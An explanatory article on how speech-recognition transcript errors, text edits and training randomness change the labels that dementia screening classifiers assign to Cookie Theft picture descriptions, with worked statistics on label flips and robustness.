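# How transcript errors and text edits change the output of dementia screening classifiers

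## From a recorded picture description to a screening label

Speech-based dementia screening uses software to estimate, from a short recording of someone talking, whether that person is cognitively impaired. Many research systems first turn the recording into text. A classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) then sorts the text into one of two groups, impaired or healthy. A misheard word, a missing sentence or a different way of marking pauses in the transcript can therefore change the result, even when what the person said is the same.

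"Impaired" can mean more than one condition. Dementia is a decline in memory, language or other thinking abilities severe enough to stop a person managing everyday life alone. Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia. *Analysis of word number and content in discourse of patients* restates an older set of clinical criteria for Alzheimer's, which require memory changes and impairment in at least one other function, such as language. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies between normal ageing and dementia. People with MCI do worse on cognitive tests than others their age but still cope with daily life. Not everyone with MCI develops dementia. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 14% do each year. Most experiments on transcripts compare healthy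 volunteers with people already diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and telling these groups apart is easier than identifying MCI.

### The Cookie Theft picture

The speech usually comes from a single task, in which an examiner shows the person a line drawing and asks for a description of everything happening in it. The drawing is the Cookie Theft picture from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a test battery for language disorders. In *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description*, Ambadi, Basche and colleagues (2021) describe a mother absent-mindedly drying dishes while the sink overflows onto the floor. Behind her, a boy on a wobbly stool takes cookies from a jar for himself and his sister, who holds out her hand. They add that the drawing is valuable because the largest dementia cohort studies all used it, and that there is nothing particularly special about the picture itself.

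Because everyone describes the same picture, a clinician can list in advance the items a full description would mention, called information units, and count how many a person names. Ambadi and colleagues used a list of 23. After adjustment for age, education and gender, 1,116 unimpaired people named an average of 13.1 different units, and 233 impaired people named 11.0. The impaired group also returned more often to units they had already mentioned, about 4.2 times compared with 3.1. A difference of about two units between group averages is too small to show whether a particular person is impaired, so classifiers combine many measures.

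Word choice also provides evidence of dementia. *Language Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease* (Lindsay, Tröger and König, 2021) explains that the disease affects meaning early. People struggle to find a specific word, pick a wrong one, or use a pronoun without making clear who or what it stands for. For example, a person with Alzheimer's disease may say "girl" where a healthy speaker would say "sister". Grammar is less affected at first. *Linguistic Indicators of Early Cognitive Decline in the DementiaBank Pitt Corpus* (Avetisyan and Kumar, 2026) measured the same tendency in 500 transcripts. Pronouns made up 14.0% of the dementia transcripts and 11.4% of the healthy ones, while nouns made up 15.6% and 18.1% respectively. Much of the evidence is therefore in ordinary short words, which a speech recogniser can easily drop or replace.

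### From sound to text, and from text to a label

*A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features* (Voleti, Liss and Berisha, 2019) describes the usual chain of processing, which starts with a recording that often contains the examiner's voice as well as the speaker's. A trained person then types a manual transcript, or a speech recogniser (ASR) produces one automatically. Manual transcripts in this field mostly follow CHAT, a format with codes for pauses, fillers and repetitions. Recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper output plain text, so researchers who want the pauses have to add them afterwards from the timing of the words.

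The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with the manual transcript and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N as the number of words in the manual transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the boy on the stool is reaching for a cookie", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "and the boy on the school is reaching for cookie". It has inserted "and", substituted "school" for "stool" and deleted "a". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The three errors count equally, though only the substitution removed the word for an object in the picture. Because insertions count too, the rate can exceed 100%.

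A classifier cannot do arithmetic on words, so the next step converts the transcript into a list of numbers, its representation. The classifier turns those numbers into a score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a total z, and squeezes z into a range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the label is "impaired", but the same transcript would be labeled "healthy" if the threshold were 0.7. The distance between the score and the threshold is called the margin, and it determines whether a change to the transcript can flip the label.

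### The main kinds of classifier

The oldest approach uses hand-built linguistic features. Researchers choose what to measure, such as the share of pronouns, the average sentence length, the number of information units, or the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). They feed these measurements to a simple model such as logistic regression, and anyone can inspect its weights to see which features affected a score.

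Word counting leaves the choice of clues to the data. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives each word in a transcript a value that rises with its frequency there and falls with its frequency across all transcripts. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, used this form:

value = (count of the word in the transcript) × log(training transcripts / (1 + transcripts containing the word))

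If 19 of 100 training transcripts contain "overflowing", a speaker who says it once gets a value of log(100/20), about 1.6, for that word. If 99 contain "cookie", its value is log(100/100), or zero, because a word that nearly everyone uses doesn't help tell speakers apart. In Samanta's logistic regression, the words weighted most strongly towards Alzheimer's disease included "going", "okay" and "happening", while "window", "reaching", "overflowing" and "sink" were weighted towards healthy. "Chair" and "spilled" were also weighted towards Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because they describe the stool and the overflowing sink less precisely. The representation ignores word order except in some two-word phrases.

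BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, takes word order and context into account. Google trained it to fill in hidden words in a large body of general text, and it converts each word or word fragment into several hundred numbers that depend on the surrounding words. To fine-tune it, researchers add a small classification layer and continue the training on labelled transcripts, which adjusts the model's weights to the new task. Fine-tuned BERT has performed well on the Cookie Theft task, generally better than classifiers that use audio or hand-built features, according to the survey of earlier work in *Beyond surface form* (2025). It is much harder to see why BERT gave a particular score.

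Finally, a researcher can give a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, written instructions without training it further. The simplest prompt includes the transcript and asks for a diagnosis. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) instead asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate each description from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven aspects, such as whether it covers the most relevant parts of the picture and whether its pronouns are clear. A conventional classifier then combined the seven ratings into a label. Unlike a one-word answer from a language model, this method provides an adjustable score.

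### The recordings that keep coming back

Nearly all of this research draws on a few collections, most of them held in DementiaBank, a shared archive of clinical speech.

The Pitt corpus comes from a University of Pittsburgh programme that assessed people between 1983 and 1988. Lindsay and colleagues report that participants had to be over 44 years old, have at least seven years of education, and initially score 10 or more on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of general cognition. Staff diagnosed patients mainly from their history of decline and a mental status examination. In 1992 they checked each diagnosis against clinical records and, if available, autopsy results. Many participants came back for later visits, so the corpus holds more recordings than people; Xu and colleagues' selection has 459 recordings from 287 people. If one person's recordings are in both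 the training data and the test data, the classifier can score higher by recognising the speaker. Logistic regression on basic text features reached 68% accuracy when Avetisyan and Kumar split transcripts at random, but 61% when they kept each speaker on one side of the split.

ADReSS, a subset of DementiaBank made for a 2020 research competition, has no repeated speakers. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, matched 78 people with Alzheimer's disease to 78 without it by age and gender, and supplied both audio and manual transcripts. The training set has 108 people and the test set has 48, with 24 in each class. The two classes in the test set have very different mean MMSE scores, 19.5 for the Alzheimer's group and 28.8 for the others.

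Each of the 48 people in that test set accounts for about 2 percentage points of accuracy, so a rise from 83.3% to 85.4% means that the classifier got one more person right. For 41 correct out of 48, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 93%, which includes the accuracies of most classifiers published for this dataset.

The follow-up competition, ADReSSo, supplied audio without manual transcripts, so entrants who wanted text had to use a speech recogniser. The preprint *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) lists 242 recordings, but the released set has 237 people, 166 for training and 71 for testing, according to *VoxCog* (2026). With 71 people in the test set, classifying one more person correctly raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

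The Wisconsin Longitudinal Study has followed a large group of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and were not recruited because of memory problems. Its 2004 and 2011 surveys included cognitive tasks, and manual transcripts of the speech are available, but *A Review of Deep Learning Approaches for Non-Invasive Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2024) notes that clinical scores for impairment are missing. Researchers have to infer who is impaired from the test results, so the labels are weaker than Pitt's, though the participants more closely resemble the people a screening programme would test.

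### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, and it hides which kind of mistake a classifier makes. Two other figures separate them:

sensitivity = impaired people labelled impaired / all impaired people

specificity = healthy people labelled healthy / all healthy people

The baseline that Luz and colleagues published with ADReSS, a simple classifier on text features, had an accuracy of 75% (36 of 48 people). It identified 15 of the 24 people with Alzheimer's disease, a sensitivity of 62.5%, and missed nine. It correctly classified 21 of the 24 healthy people, a specificity of 87.5%. A lower threshold would have caught some of the nine missed patients, but would probably have flagged more healthy people too. With 24 people in each group, one changed classification moves sensitivity or specificity by 4.2 percentage points.

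The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen impaired person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ADReSS test set contains 24 × 24 = 576 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that about 518 of them are in the right order. The AUC can stay the same even when screening labels change. If a new recogniser lowered everybody's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but some patients just above the threshold would lose their "impaired" label.

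### How well current classifiers do

The best recent results on the ADReSS family of datasets are around 90%, from systems that use the sound, with or without the words. *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both merged the ADReSS and ADReSSo test sets. *ADReasoner* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an audio model on Pitt recordings from speakers absent from its training data.

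| Work | Input | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Audio and recognised text | 119 people | 92.4% (110 people) |
| Huang and colleagues | Recognised text only | The same 119 | 85.7% (102 people) |
| Cui and colleagues | Audio | ADReSS and ADReSSo, pooled | 89.3% |
| Cui and colleagues | Text only | The same | 80.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Text, rated by Claude | 48 people, ADReSS | 85% (41 people) |
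| Liu and colleagues | Audio | 109 Pitt recordings | 81.1% |
| Samanta | Recognised text, TF-IDF | 166 people, ADReSSo, cross-validation | 78.5% (mean of sensitivity and specificity) |

The top figure, 92.4% on the test set, may be too high, and a figure in the high 80s is a safer estimate. Huang and colleagues tried four classifiers on the same representation. The neural network that reached 92.4% had the lowest score of the four in cross-validation (repeated trials on held-out parts of the training data), at 77.0%. The other three scored between 82% and 85% in cross-validation and between 85% and 90% on the test set.

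General-purpose models do much worse when a researcher simply asks them for a diagnosis. On the Pitt recordings, Liu and colleagues got 66.4% from OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 and 63.1% from Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash. Cui and colleagues got 63.7% from an older Gemini model on the pooled data, even with worked examples in the prompt.

Accuracy also drops when the data aren't evenly split between people with clear Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. On two newer English collections, Liu and colleagues' model averaged 74.4%. Healthy people make up 84% of one collection and 80% of the other, so a program that labeled everyone healthy would have been more accurate, but with a sensitivity of zero. Li and colleagues sorted 1,189 people into healthy, MCI and Alzheimer's disease. Their best audio model was 73.1% accurate, and their best text model, BERT with pauses marked, was 66.2% accurate. Labeling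 everyone healthy would have been 59% accurate. Only 81 of the 1,189 people had MCI, and the models were least reliable on that group. On a Chinese hospital dataset with the same three categories, Cui and colleagues' system was between 51% and 64% accurate, depending on the speaking task.

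## How a changed transcript flips a label

A classifier can be equally accurate on two versions of the same transcripts and still mislabel different people. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested one classifier on the 48 people in the ADReSS test set, first with manual transcripts and then with the output of a speech recogniser that had a word error rate of 33.9%. The classifier labelled 42 people correctly (88%) each time, but eight people's labels changed between the two versions.

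### One classifier, two sets of transcripts

Kang and colleagues trained their recogniser on 1,000 hours of general English speech and adapted it with 59 hours from the Pitt corpus, the collection that ADReSS comes from.

The classifier first used BERT, without fine-tuning, to turn each transcript into a single embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Principal component analysis then compressed the list to 108 numbers while keeping as much of the variation between transcripts as possible. Finally, a linear support vector machine (SVM) placed a flat boundary between the healthy and the impaired speakers, leaving as wide a gap as it could. Kang and colleagues fitted the compression and the boundary on the manual transcripts of the 108 training speakers and changed neither afterwards, so any difference between the two test runs came from the text.

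| Transcripts | Impaired, labelled impaired | Impaired, labelled healthy | Healthy, labelled healthy | Healthy, labelled impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Recognised | 23 | 1 | 19 | 5 |

With the recognised text, sensitivity rose from 83.3% to 95.8%, and specificity fell from 91.7% to 79.2%. There were three more false positives, each of which would mean needless follow-up tests for a healthy person in a clinic. Kang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.88 for both runs, but this probably doesn't measure how well either run ranked the 48 people. It equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is the result of calculating AUC from the predicted labels instead of the scores.

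These totals show only the net change. The classifier labelled three more healthy people "impaired" and missed three fewer patients, so at least six labels flipped. Kang and colleagues report that 40 labels stayed the same, which means eight flipped. They list three healthy people who became false positives and four missed patients whom the classifier now detected. The paper describes the eighth person as another missed patient who became a detected one, but also counts the case as an extra "healthy" label, which is contradictory. The totals add up only if the classifier detected this patient on the manual transcript and missed them on the recognised one (20 + 4 − 1 = 23).

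| True state | Label unchanged | Healthy to impaired | Impaired to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (24 people) | 19 | 4, now right | 1, now wrong |
| Healthy (24 people) | 21 | 3, now wrong | 0 |

Between the two sets of transcripts, four people's labels went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. It made six mistakes on each set, and only two people, both healthy, were mislabeled both times.

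### What equal accuracy leaves open

The flip rate is 8 out of 48, or 17%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance in which people were in the test set. A different recogniser, or a classifier trained on other speakers, could give a rate outside that range.

Accuracy puts only a loose limit on the number of flips. Two sets of labels can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so there can't be more flips than mistakes in both sets together, here 6 + 6 = 12. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives this limit for churn, the disagreement between two separately trained models. It also points out that two imperfect models can agree on every case, so accuracy alone doesn't determine churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with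 accuracies of 90% and 91%, which may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. The same arithmetic applies when the classifier stays fixed and the transcript changes.

Researchers often compare two classifiers on the same people with McNemar's test. It ignores everyone whose result stayed the same and compares the two kinds of change. With b people going from right to wrong and c going from wrong to right,

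z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z far from zero is evidence that one version is more accurate. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, b and c are both 4, so z is zero and the exact test gives p = 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. The result would be the same with one flip in each direction or with 20. A finding of "no significant difference" on McNemar's test therefore doesn't show whether individual labels are stable.

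Seven labels changed from healthy to impaired and one changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in 18 of 256 cases, so the exact p-value is 0.07. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too cautious. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value and here gives 0.039. This is moderate evidence that recognition errors pushed labels towards "impaired" in this system. The evidence that they create false positives is weaker, since it rests on three healthy people whose labels all changed to "impaired" (exact p = 0.25).

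### Distance from the threshold

For their SVM, Kang and colleagues calculated the score as a signed distance from the boundary:

d = (w·x + b) / ||w||

Here x is the compressed embedding of the transcript, and w·x + b is a weighted total like the one in logistic regression, with weights w and constant b (unrelated to the b in McNemar's test). Dividing the total by ||w||, the length of w, turns it into a distance, d. The threshold is zero, so a negative d gives the label "healthy" and a positive d gives "impaired". The absolute value of d is the person's margin.

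If a recogniser changes the embedding from x to x′, the score changes by

w·(x′ − x) / ||w||

The label flips only if this change points towards the boundary and is larger than the margin. An invented example with two numbers instead of 108 shows why direction matters. Suppose w = (3, 4), so that ||w|| = 5, and b = −5. A transcript at x = (1, 0) has d = (3 − 5)/5 = −0.4 and the label "healthy". One set of recognition errors moves the embedding by (0.4, −0.3), parallel to the boundary, so the score changes by (1.2 − 1.2)/5 = 0. Another set moves it the same distance, but by (0.3, 0.4), and the score rises by (0.9 + 1.6)/5 = 0.5. The new score is +0.1, and the label flips to "impaired".

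The word error rate probably predicts flips poorly, because it doesn't measure the margin or the direction in which the embedding moved. One misheard word can flip the label of someone with a tiny margin, while someone far from the boundary may keep the same label despite a very bad transcript. Kang and colleagues don't give the margins of the eight people who flipped, so their study can't confirm this pattern. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, changed the models and not the patients' data, but they did find that decisions flipped mostly near the threshold, both in simulated data and in models that predict death after a heart attack.

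Recognition errors may raise nearly everyone's score by a similar amount, and they may also scatter individual scores up and down. A clinic could largely correct a general rise by setting a higher threshold for recognised text, but that would not correct the scatter. Seven flips in one direction suggest a general rise, though the score of the patient who went from detected to missed must have fallen. Kang and colleagues used the threshold from the manual transcripts throughout, so some of the extra false positives may occur because that threshold doesn't suit recognised text.

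### Which words moved the score

To explain why 40 labels stayed the same despite so many errors, Kang and colleagues looked at which words the recogniser got wrong. They used a standard list to separate function words, such as "the", "and" and "is", from all others. They also listed just under 40 words that name the picture's contents, such as "cookie", "sink", "overflow" and "mother".

Function words made up 58% of the words these 40 people said and 60% of the recognition errors. Picture words had an error rate of 14.3%, less than half the overall rate. They accounted for only 9% of the errors, although these figures imply that they made up about a fifth of everything said. Kang and colleagues suggest that the recogniser made fewer errors on picture words because they came up often in its training data and because most of them have more syllables than function words, which makes them easier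 to recognise.

They think the label survives because most errors hit words that matter little. This is plausible, but the error counts can't establish it because they leave out the eight people whose labels flipped. If picture words also made up 9% of those people's errors, the explanation would fail. The 40 people whose labels did not change do seem to have had somewhat better transcripts, with 1,400 errors in 4,471 words, or 31%, compared with 33.9% overall. That would fit a simpler explanation, that the people whose labels flipped had more errors of every kind. The difference may also come from how the study counted inserted words.

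The word-removal experiments are better evidence, because Kang and colleagues controlled what changed. They removed a random 10% of the function words from the manual transcripts, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. For comparison, they removed the same number of other words. In a second version, they replaced words with random ones. After each step, they recalculated d and averaged it over the participants.

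The average began on the healthy side of the threshold. Removing function words moved it towards the threshold, but not across, even when all of them were gone. Removing other words moved it across easily. Removing picture words also moved it across, but only after about 70% of them were gone, while removing the same number of words from outside the picture list did not. Kang and colleagues had expected picture words to have a stronger effect. They suggest that BERT also picks up information beyond single words, such as sentence length and how words combine.

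The average score reaches the threshold when 70% of the picture words are removed, but individual speakers' labels can flip at other points or not at all. For example, if three healthy speakers score −0.2, −0.5 and −1.4, and each 10% of picture words removed adds 0.1 to every score, the average starts at −0.7 and reaches the threshold of zero at 70%. The first speaker reaches it at 20% and the second at 50%, while the third is still labelled healthy with every picture word removed. The study's average is even harder to interpret if it includes the impaired speakers, since most of them were on the impaired side from the start. A count of flipped labels at each step would have shown directly when people's labels change.

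The comparison between deleting function words and deleting other words is also uneven. There are more function words, so if equal numbers of each are deleted, the other words run out when about three-quarters of the function words are gone. The comparison transcript would then contain only function words, such as "the", "is" and "on". No recogniser produces a transcript like that, and a change in its score is unsurprising.

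Samanta's word-counting classifier helps explain why losing picture words should push a score towards "impaired". Its weight for "sink" is −0.10. If the word had a value of 1 in someone's transcript and the recogniser missed it, the total z would rise by about 0.10. For a person at z = −0.05, that would move the score from 0.49 to 0.51 and flip the label. Losing "going", which has a weight of +0.17, would lower z instead. The program also discards common function words before counting, so dropping "the" makes no difference.

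BERT has no such list of weights, and function words can affect its score. Kang and colleagues found that removing all function words raised the dementia score, even though many of these words are pronouns, which Avetisyan and Kumar found to be more common in dementia transcripts. The loss of length and grammar may have outweighed the loss of pronouns, but Kang and colleagues did not remove pronouns separately, so their experiment can't confirm this.

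The study also does not show that recognition errors are harmless or helpful in general. It reports one accuracy for one recogniser, and *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (2025) later found that some recognised transcripts gave higher accuracy on ADReSS than the manual ones. Similarly, Kang and colleagues' classifier detected four patients only on recognised text. Their new labels were correct, but the classifier may have assigned them because the recogniser had damaged the descriptions.

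### When a label should change and when it should not

A low flip rate is only half of what a screening tool needs, because a classifier that gave everyone the same label would never flip. The tool also needs to respond to lost evidence. Stability means that the label stays the same when a change to the transcript leaves the clinical evidence intact, for example when "a boy" becomes "the boy". Responsiveness means that the score moves when the evidence disappears, for example when every mention of the overflowing sink is removed. Responsiveness is defined by the score because a transcript that scores far from the threshold can lose a good deal of evidence and still deserve the same label.

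Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned both requirements into a general method for testing language software. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the output and counts how often it does. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a known direction and counts how often it moves the wrong way. They tried both tests on Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping place names changed the result in 20.8% of the tests. Adding a plainly negative sentence, such as "You are lame", made the tool rate the text as clearly more positive in 34.6%.

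Neither test requires the correct label for each text. That would be useful in dementia screening, where diagnosed speakers are scarce. A researcher could run thousands of edited picture descriptions through a classifier without knowing which speakers were ill. Deciding which edits leave the evidence intact is harder. *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) found that healthy speakers in the ADReSS training set said "um" about two and a half times as often as patients, so deleting this filler as noise could remove evidence.

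Marking the evidence beforehand is one way to make that decision explicit. *CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links each of 6,600 questions about intensive-care records to the measurements that determine its answer. A tester can then remove only those measurements, or remove everything else. Information units could serve the same purpose in picture descriptions, and Jekaterina Novikova has tested BERT classifiers by removing these units.

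Making a classifier more stable can also make it less responsive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that neural networks can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also fail to respond to changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that existing defences against the first problem made the second worse, because the mathematical measure of a "small" change did not match what people would consider small. Word error rate has the same weakness. If researchers trained a dementia classifier to ignore any change of up to 30% of the words, they would also be training it to ignore the loss of "sink", "water" and "overflowing".

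Recognition errors put the two requirements in conflict. Suppose a healthy woman mentions the overflowing sink and the recogniser drops the phrase. Her speech hasn't changed, so her label shouldn't either. But the transcript now reads like a description by someone who never noticed the sink, so a responsive classifier will raise her dementia score. No classifier that reads only this transcript can tell her apart from a patient who left the sink out, so fixing the error requires a better recogniser or use of the audio.

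This also makes Kang and colleagues' eight flips hard to judge. Some may be failures of stability, caused by errors in words that carried no evidence, while others may be reasonable responses to transcripts that had lost meaningful content. To tell which are which, someone would have to compare the eight pairs of transcripts and mark what the recogniser had removed.

### Flips without any change to the text

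Labels can also flip when the transcript stays the same. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Retraining with a different seed produces a slightly different classifier, which may move some people's scores across the threshold.

This did not cause the flips in Kang and colleagues' experiment, because they used the same fitted classifier for both sets of transcripts. Refitting it on the same data would probably change little either, since a linear SVM has a single best boundary for a given training set. Similarly, when Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression with a method that has no random steps, changing the seed did not change any patient's prediction.

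Fine-tuned BERT, by contrast, can change a person's label even when the transcript stays the same. *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* reports 50 runs on the 108 ADReSS training speakers that differed only in the random seed. In each run, a model trained on 107 people labelled the remaining one, and this was repeated until everyone had a label. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 86%, or from about 81 to 93 people labelled correctly. The best and worst runs must therefore have given different labels to at least 12 people, and probably more, since flips in opposite directions cancel out. Taking a majority vote over many runs narrowed the range and raised the average accuracy.

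Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, ran each experiment with 15 random seeds on the same 48 test speakers that Kang and colleagues used. The standard deviation of the accuracy was mostly between 2 and 4 percentage points, or one to two people. Their headline accuracy of 95.8% (46 people) came from the best run, while the same system averaged 87.9% (about 42 people). Anyone who compared that best run with an ordinary run on different transcripts could mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of the text.

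Individual labels can change even when accuracy barely does. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on a range of language tasks with five random seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two models with different seeds disagreed on 5.2% of answers on average. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and the disagreement was 21%.

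Changing the training examples can affect a prediction more than changing the seed. In a simulation, Miller and Blume trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 500 cases and looked at patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. When only the seed changed, the predicted risk for such a patient typically varied over a range of about 14 percentage points. With different training samples, the range was 49 points for the network and 26 for logistic regression. With 5,000 training cases, the ranges for different samples shrank to 15 points for the network and 8 for logistic regression.

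Kang and colleagues trained the SVM on 108 speakers, using 108 numbers for each. With as many numbers per speaker as there are speakers, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two training groups perfectly, even if the diagnoses are random. Many quite different boundaries would fit the training speakers equally well, so a different group of 108 people might have produced a noticeably different one.

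In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured how many labels flip when classifiers that predict the properties of molecules and materials are retrained on random resamples of their training data. On nine datasets, accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points between two retrainings, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the labels flipped. The flip rate for the smallest dataset, with 304 training molecules, was 16.8%, almost the same as the 17% from Kang and colleagues' change of transcript. Molecules are very different from picture descriptions, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that replacing manual transcripts with recognised ones may flip about as many labels as recruiting a different set of training speakers would.

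Prastalo and Jablonka also found that averaging networks trained on different resamples reduced these flips by 40% to 54%, while averaging networks with different seeds did not reliably reduce them. A majority vote over seeds, as in *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, can therefore make a classifier look steady even though its labels depend heavily on who was in the training set.

These other sources of flips matter most when researchers retrain the classifier for each kind of transcript, as matched training requires. Suppose changing only the transcript flips 17% of labels and changing only the seed flips 10%. If the two acted independently, changing both would flip the labels of about 24% of people (17 + 10, minus 3.4 for the labels that flip twice and end up where they began). Researchers could not tell from that figure how much the transcript had contributed. To find out, they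 can train with several seeds on each kind of transcript and count how often two seeds disagree when the transcripts are the same. If labels flip more often than this baseline between the two kinds of transcript, only the excess is evidence that the text had an effect.

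## Deleted, inserted and substituted words: controlled experiments

A speech recogniser deletes, inserts and substitutes words in the same transcript, so comparing its output with a manual transcript doesn't show which kind of error changed a label. Researchers can isolate each kind by adding it alone to manual transcripts at a chosen rate. Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova did this in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2019), using a classifier built on linguistic features, and concluded that deletions harm its performance most. Their classifier is of a type used before fine-tuned BERT, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

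### Adding errors at random

Balagopalan and colleagues used 409 recordings from the Pitt corpus, of which 180 came from 117 people with Alzheimer's disease and 229 from 93 healthy people. They calculated 507 features for each recording. About 300 of these describe vocabulary, sentence structure or coherence, and most of the others measure the sound of the voice. A small neural network with two hidden layers of ten units used these features to label each recording.

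They then altered randomly chosen words in the manual transcripts to reach word error rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. For a deletion, they removed the word. For a substitution, they considered the 2,000 most common words in a language model of conversational speech and used the one that could be reached by adding, dropping or changing the fewest speech sounds. "Mother" becomes "other" by losing one sound. For an insertion, they added the word most likely to come next according to the same model, or the second most likely if the first was already there. When the model didn't contain the original word, they used a random common word.

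To check whether the simulated errors resembled real recognition errors, they used BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They scored a real recogniser's output and the simulated transcripts against the manual transcripts. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 on the Pitt recordings and 0.66 on a second dataset. This is modest support, since it shows only that the simulation tended to do the most damage to the same transcripts as the recogniser. The correlation would be just as high if the simulation always did more damage, and BLEU doesn't distinguish between losing "sink" and losing "the".

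### What each kind of error cost

Balagopalan and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of "impaired" labels that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

They averaged the F1 scores for the two classes, which gave 79.8% on unaltered transcripts. The paper gives the losses at 40% errors as percentages but doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original F1. The last column below allows for both readings and assumes that accuracy fell by about as much as F1.

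| Errors added to 40% of words | Loss of F1 | Extra recordings mislabelled, out of 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | More than 10% | At least 33 to 41 |
| Substitutions | 6.3% | About 21 to 26 |
| Insertions | 2.8% | About 9 to 11 |

The gaps between the three widened at higher error rates. These are net figures, and the study didn't count how many individual classifications changed. The results may also understate the effect on a text-only classifier, since the classifier tested also used voice measurements, which the transcript errors didn't change.

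For comparison, Balagopalan and colleagues added random noise directly to the features. F1 fell with noise much as it did with insertions and substitutions, but it fell more steeply with deletions. They took this as evidence that deletions have an effect of their own. But the comparison depends on an arbitrary scale. A noise level of 40% means random changes with a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the feature, and there is no particular reason to equate that with errors in 40% of the words.

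They also ran the classifier on the output of a real recogniser. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, which means about 21 fewer recordings were classified correctly, roughly 15 from healthy people and six from patients. More than half of the recogniser's errors were deletions. The paper doesn't give the recogniser's overall word error rate, so the simulated losses can't be tested against this drop.

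### Why deletions might do more damage

The proposed cause is that deletions break up sentences and the classifier relies heavily on sentence structure. The invented sentence "the boy takes a cookie while the mother dries the dishes" shows how this could work. It has 11 words and two clauses, and it names four things in the picture. Two errors of any kind give it a word error rate of 18%.

| Version | Words | Different words / all words | Clauses | Things named in the picture |
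|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 0.82 | 2 | 4 |
| Deletions: "the boy takes a cookie the mother the dishes" | 9 | 0.78 | 1 | 4 |
| Substitutions: "the toy takes a cookie while the other dries the dishes" | 11 | 0.82 | 2 | 2 |
| Insertions: "the boy takes a cookie and while the mother dries the dishes and" | 13 | 0.77 | 2 | 4 |

Deleting "while" and "dries" removes a clause, but the sentence still names all four people and objects. The substitutions keep the sentence structure but remove the boy and the mother. The insertions keep every original word but lengthen the sentence and lower its type-token ratio. The effect of a deletion also depends on which words are removed. Deleting "boy" and "cookie" instead would have kept both verbs but lost two of those four people and objects.

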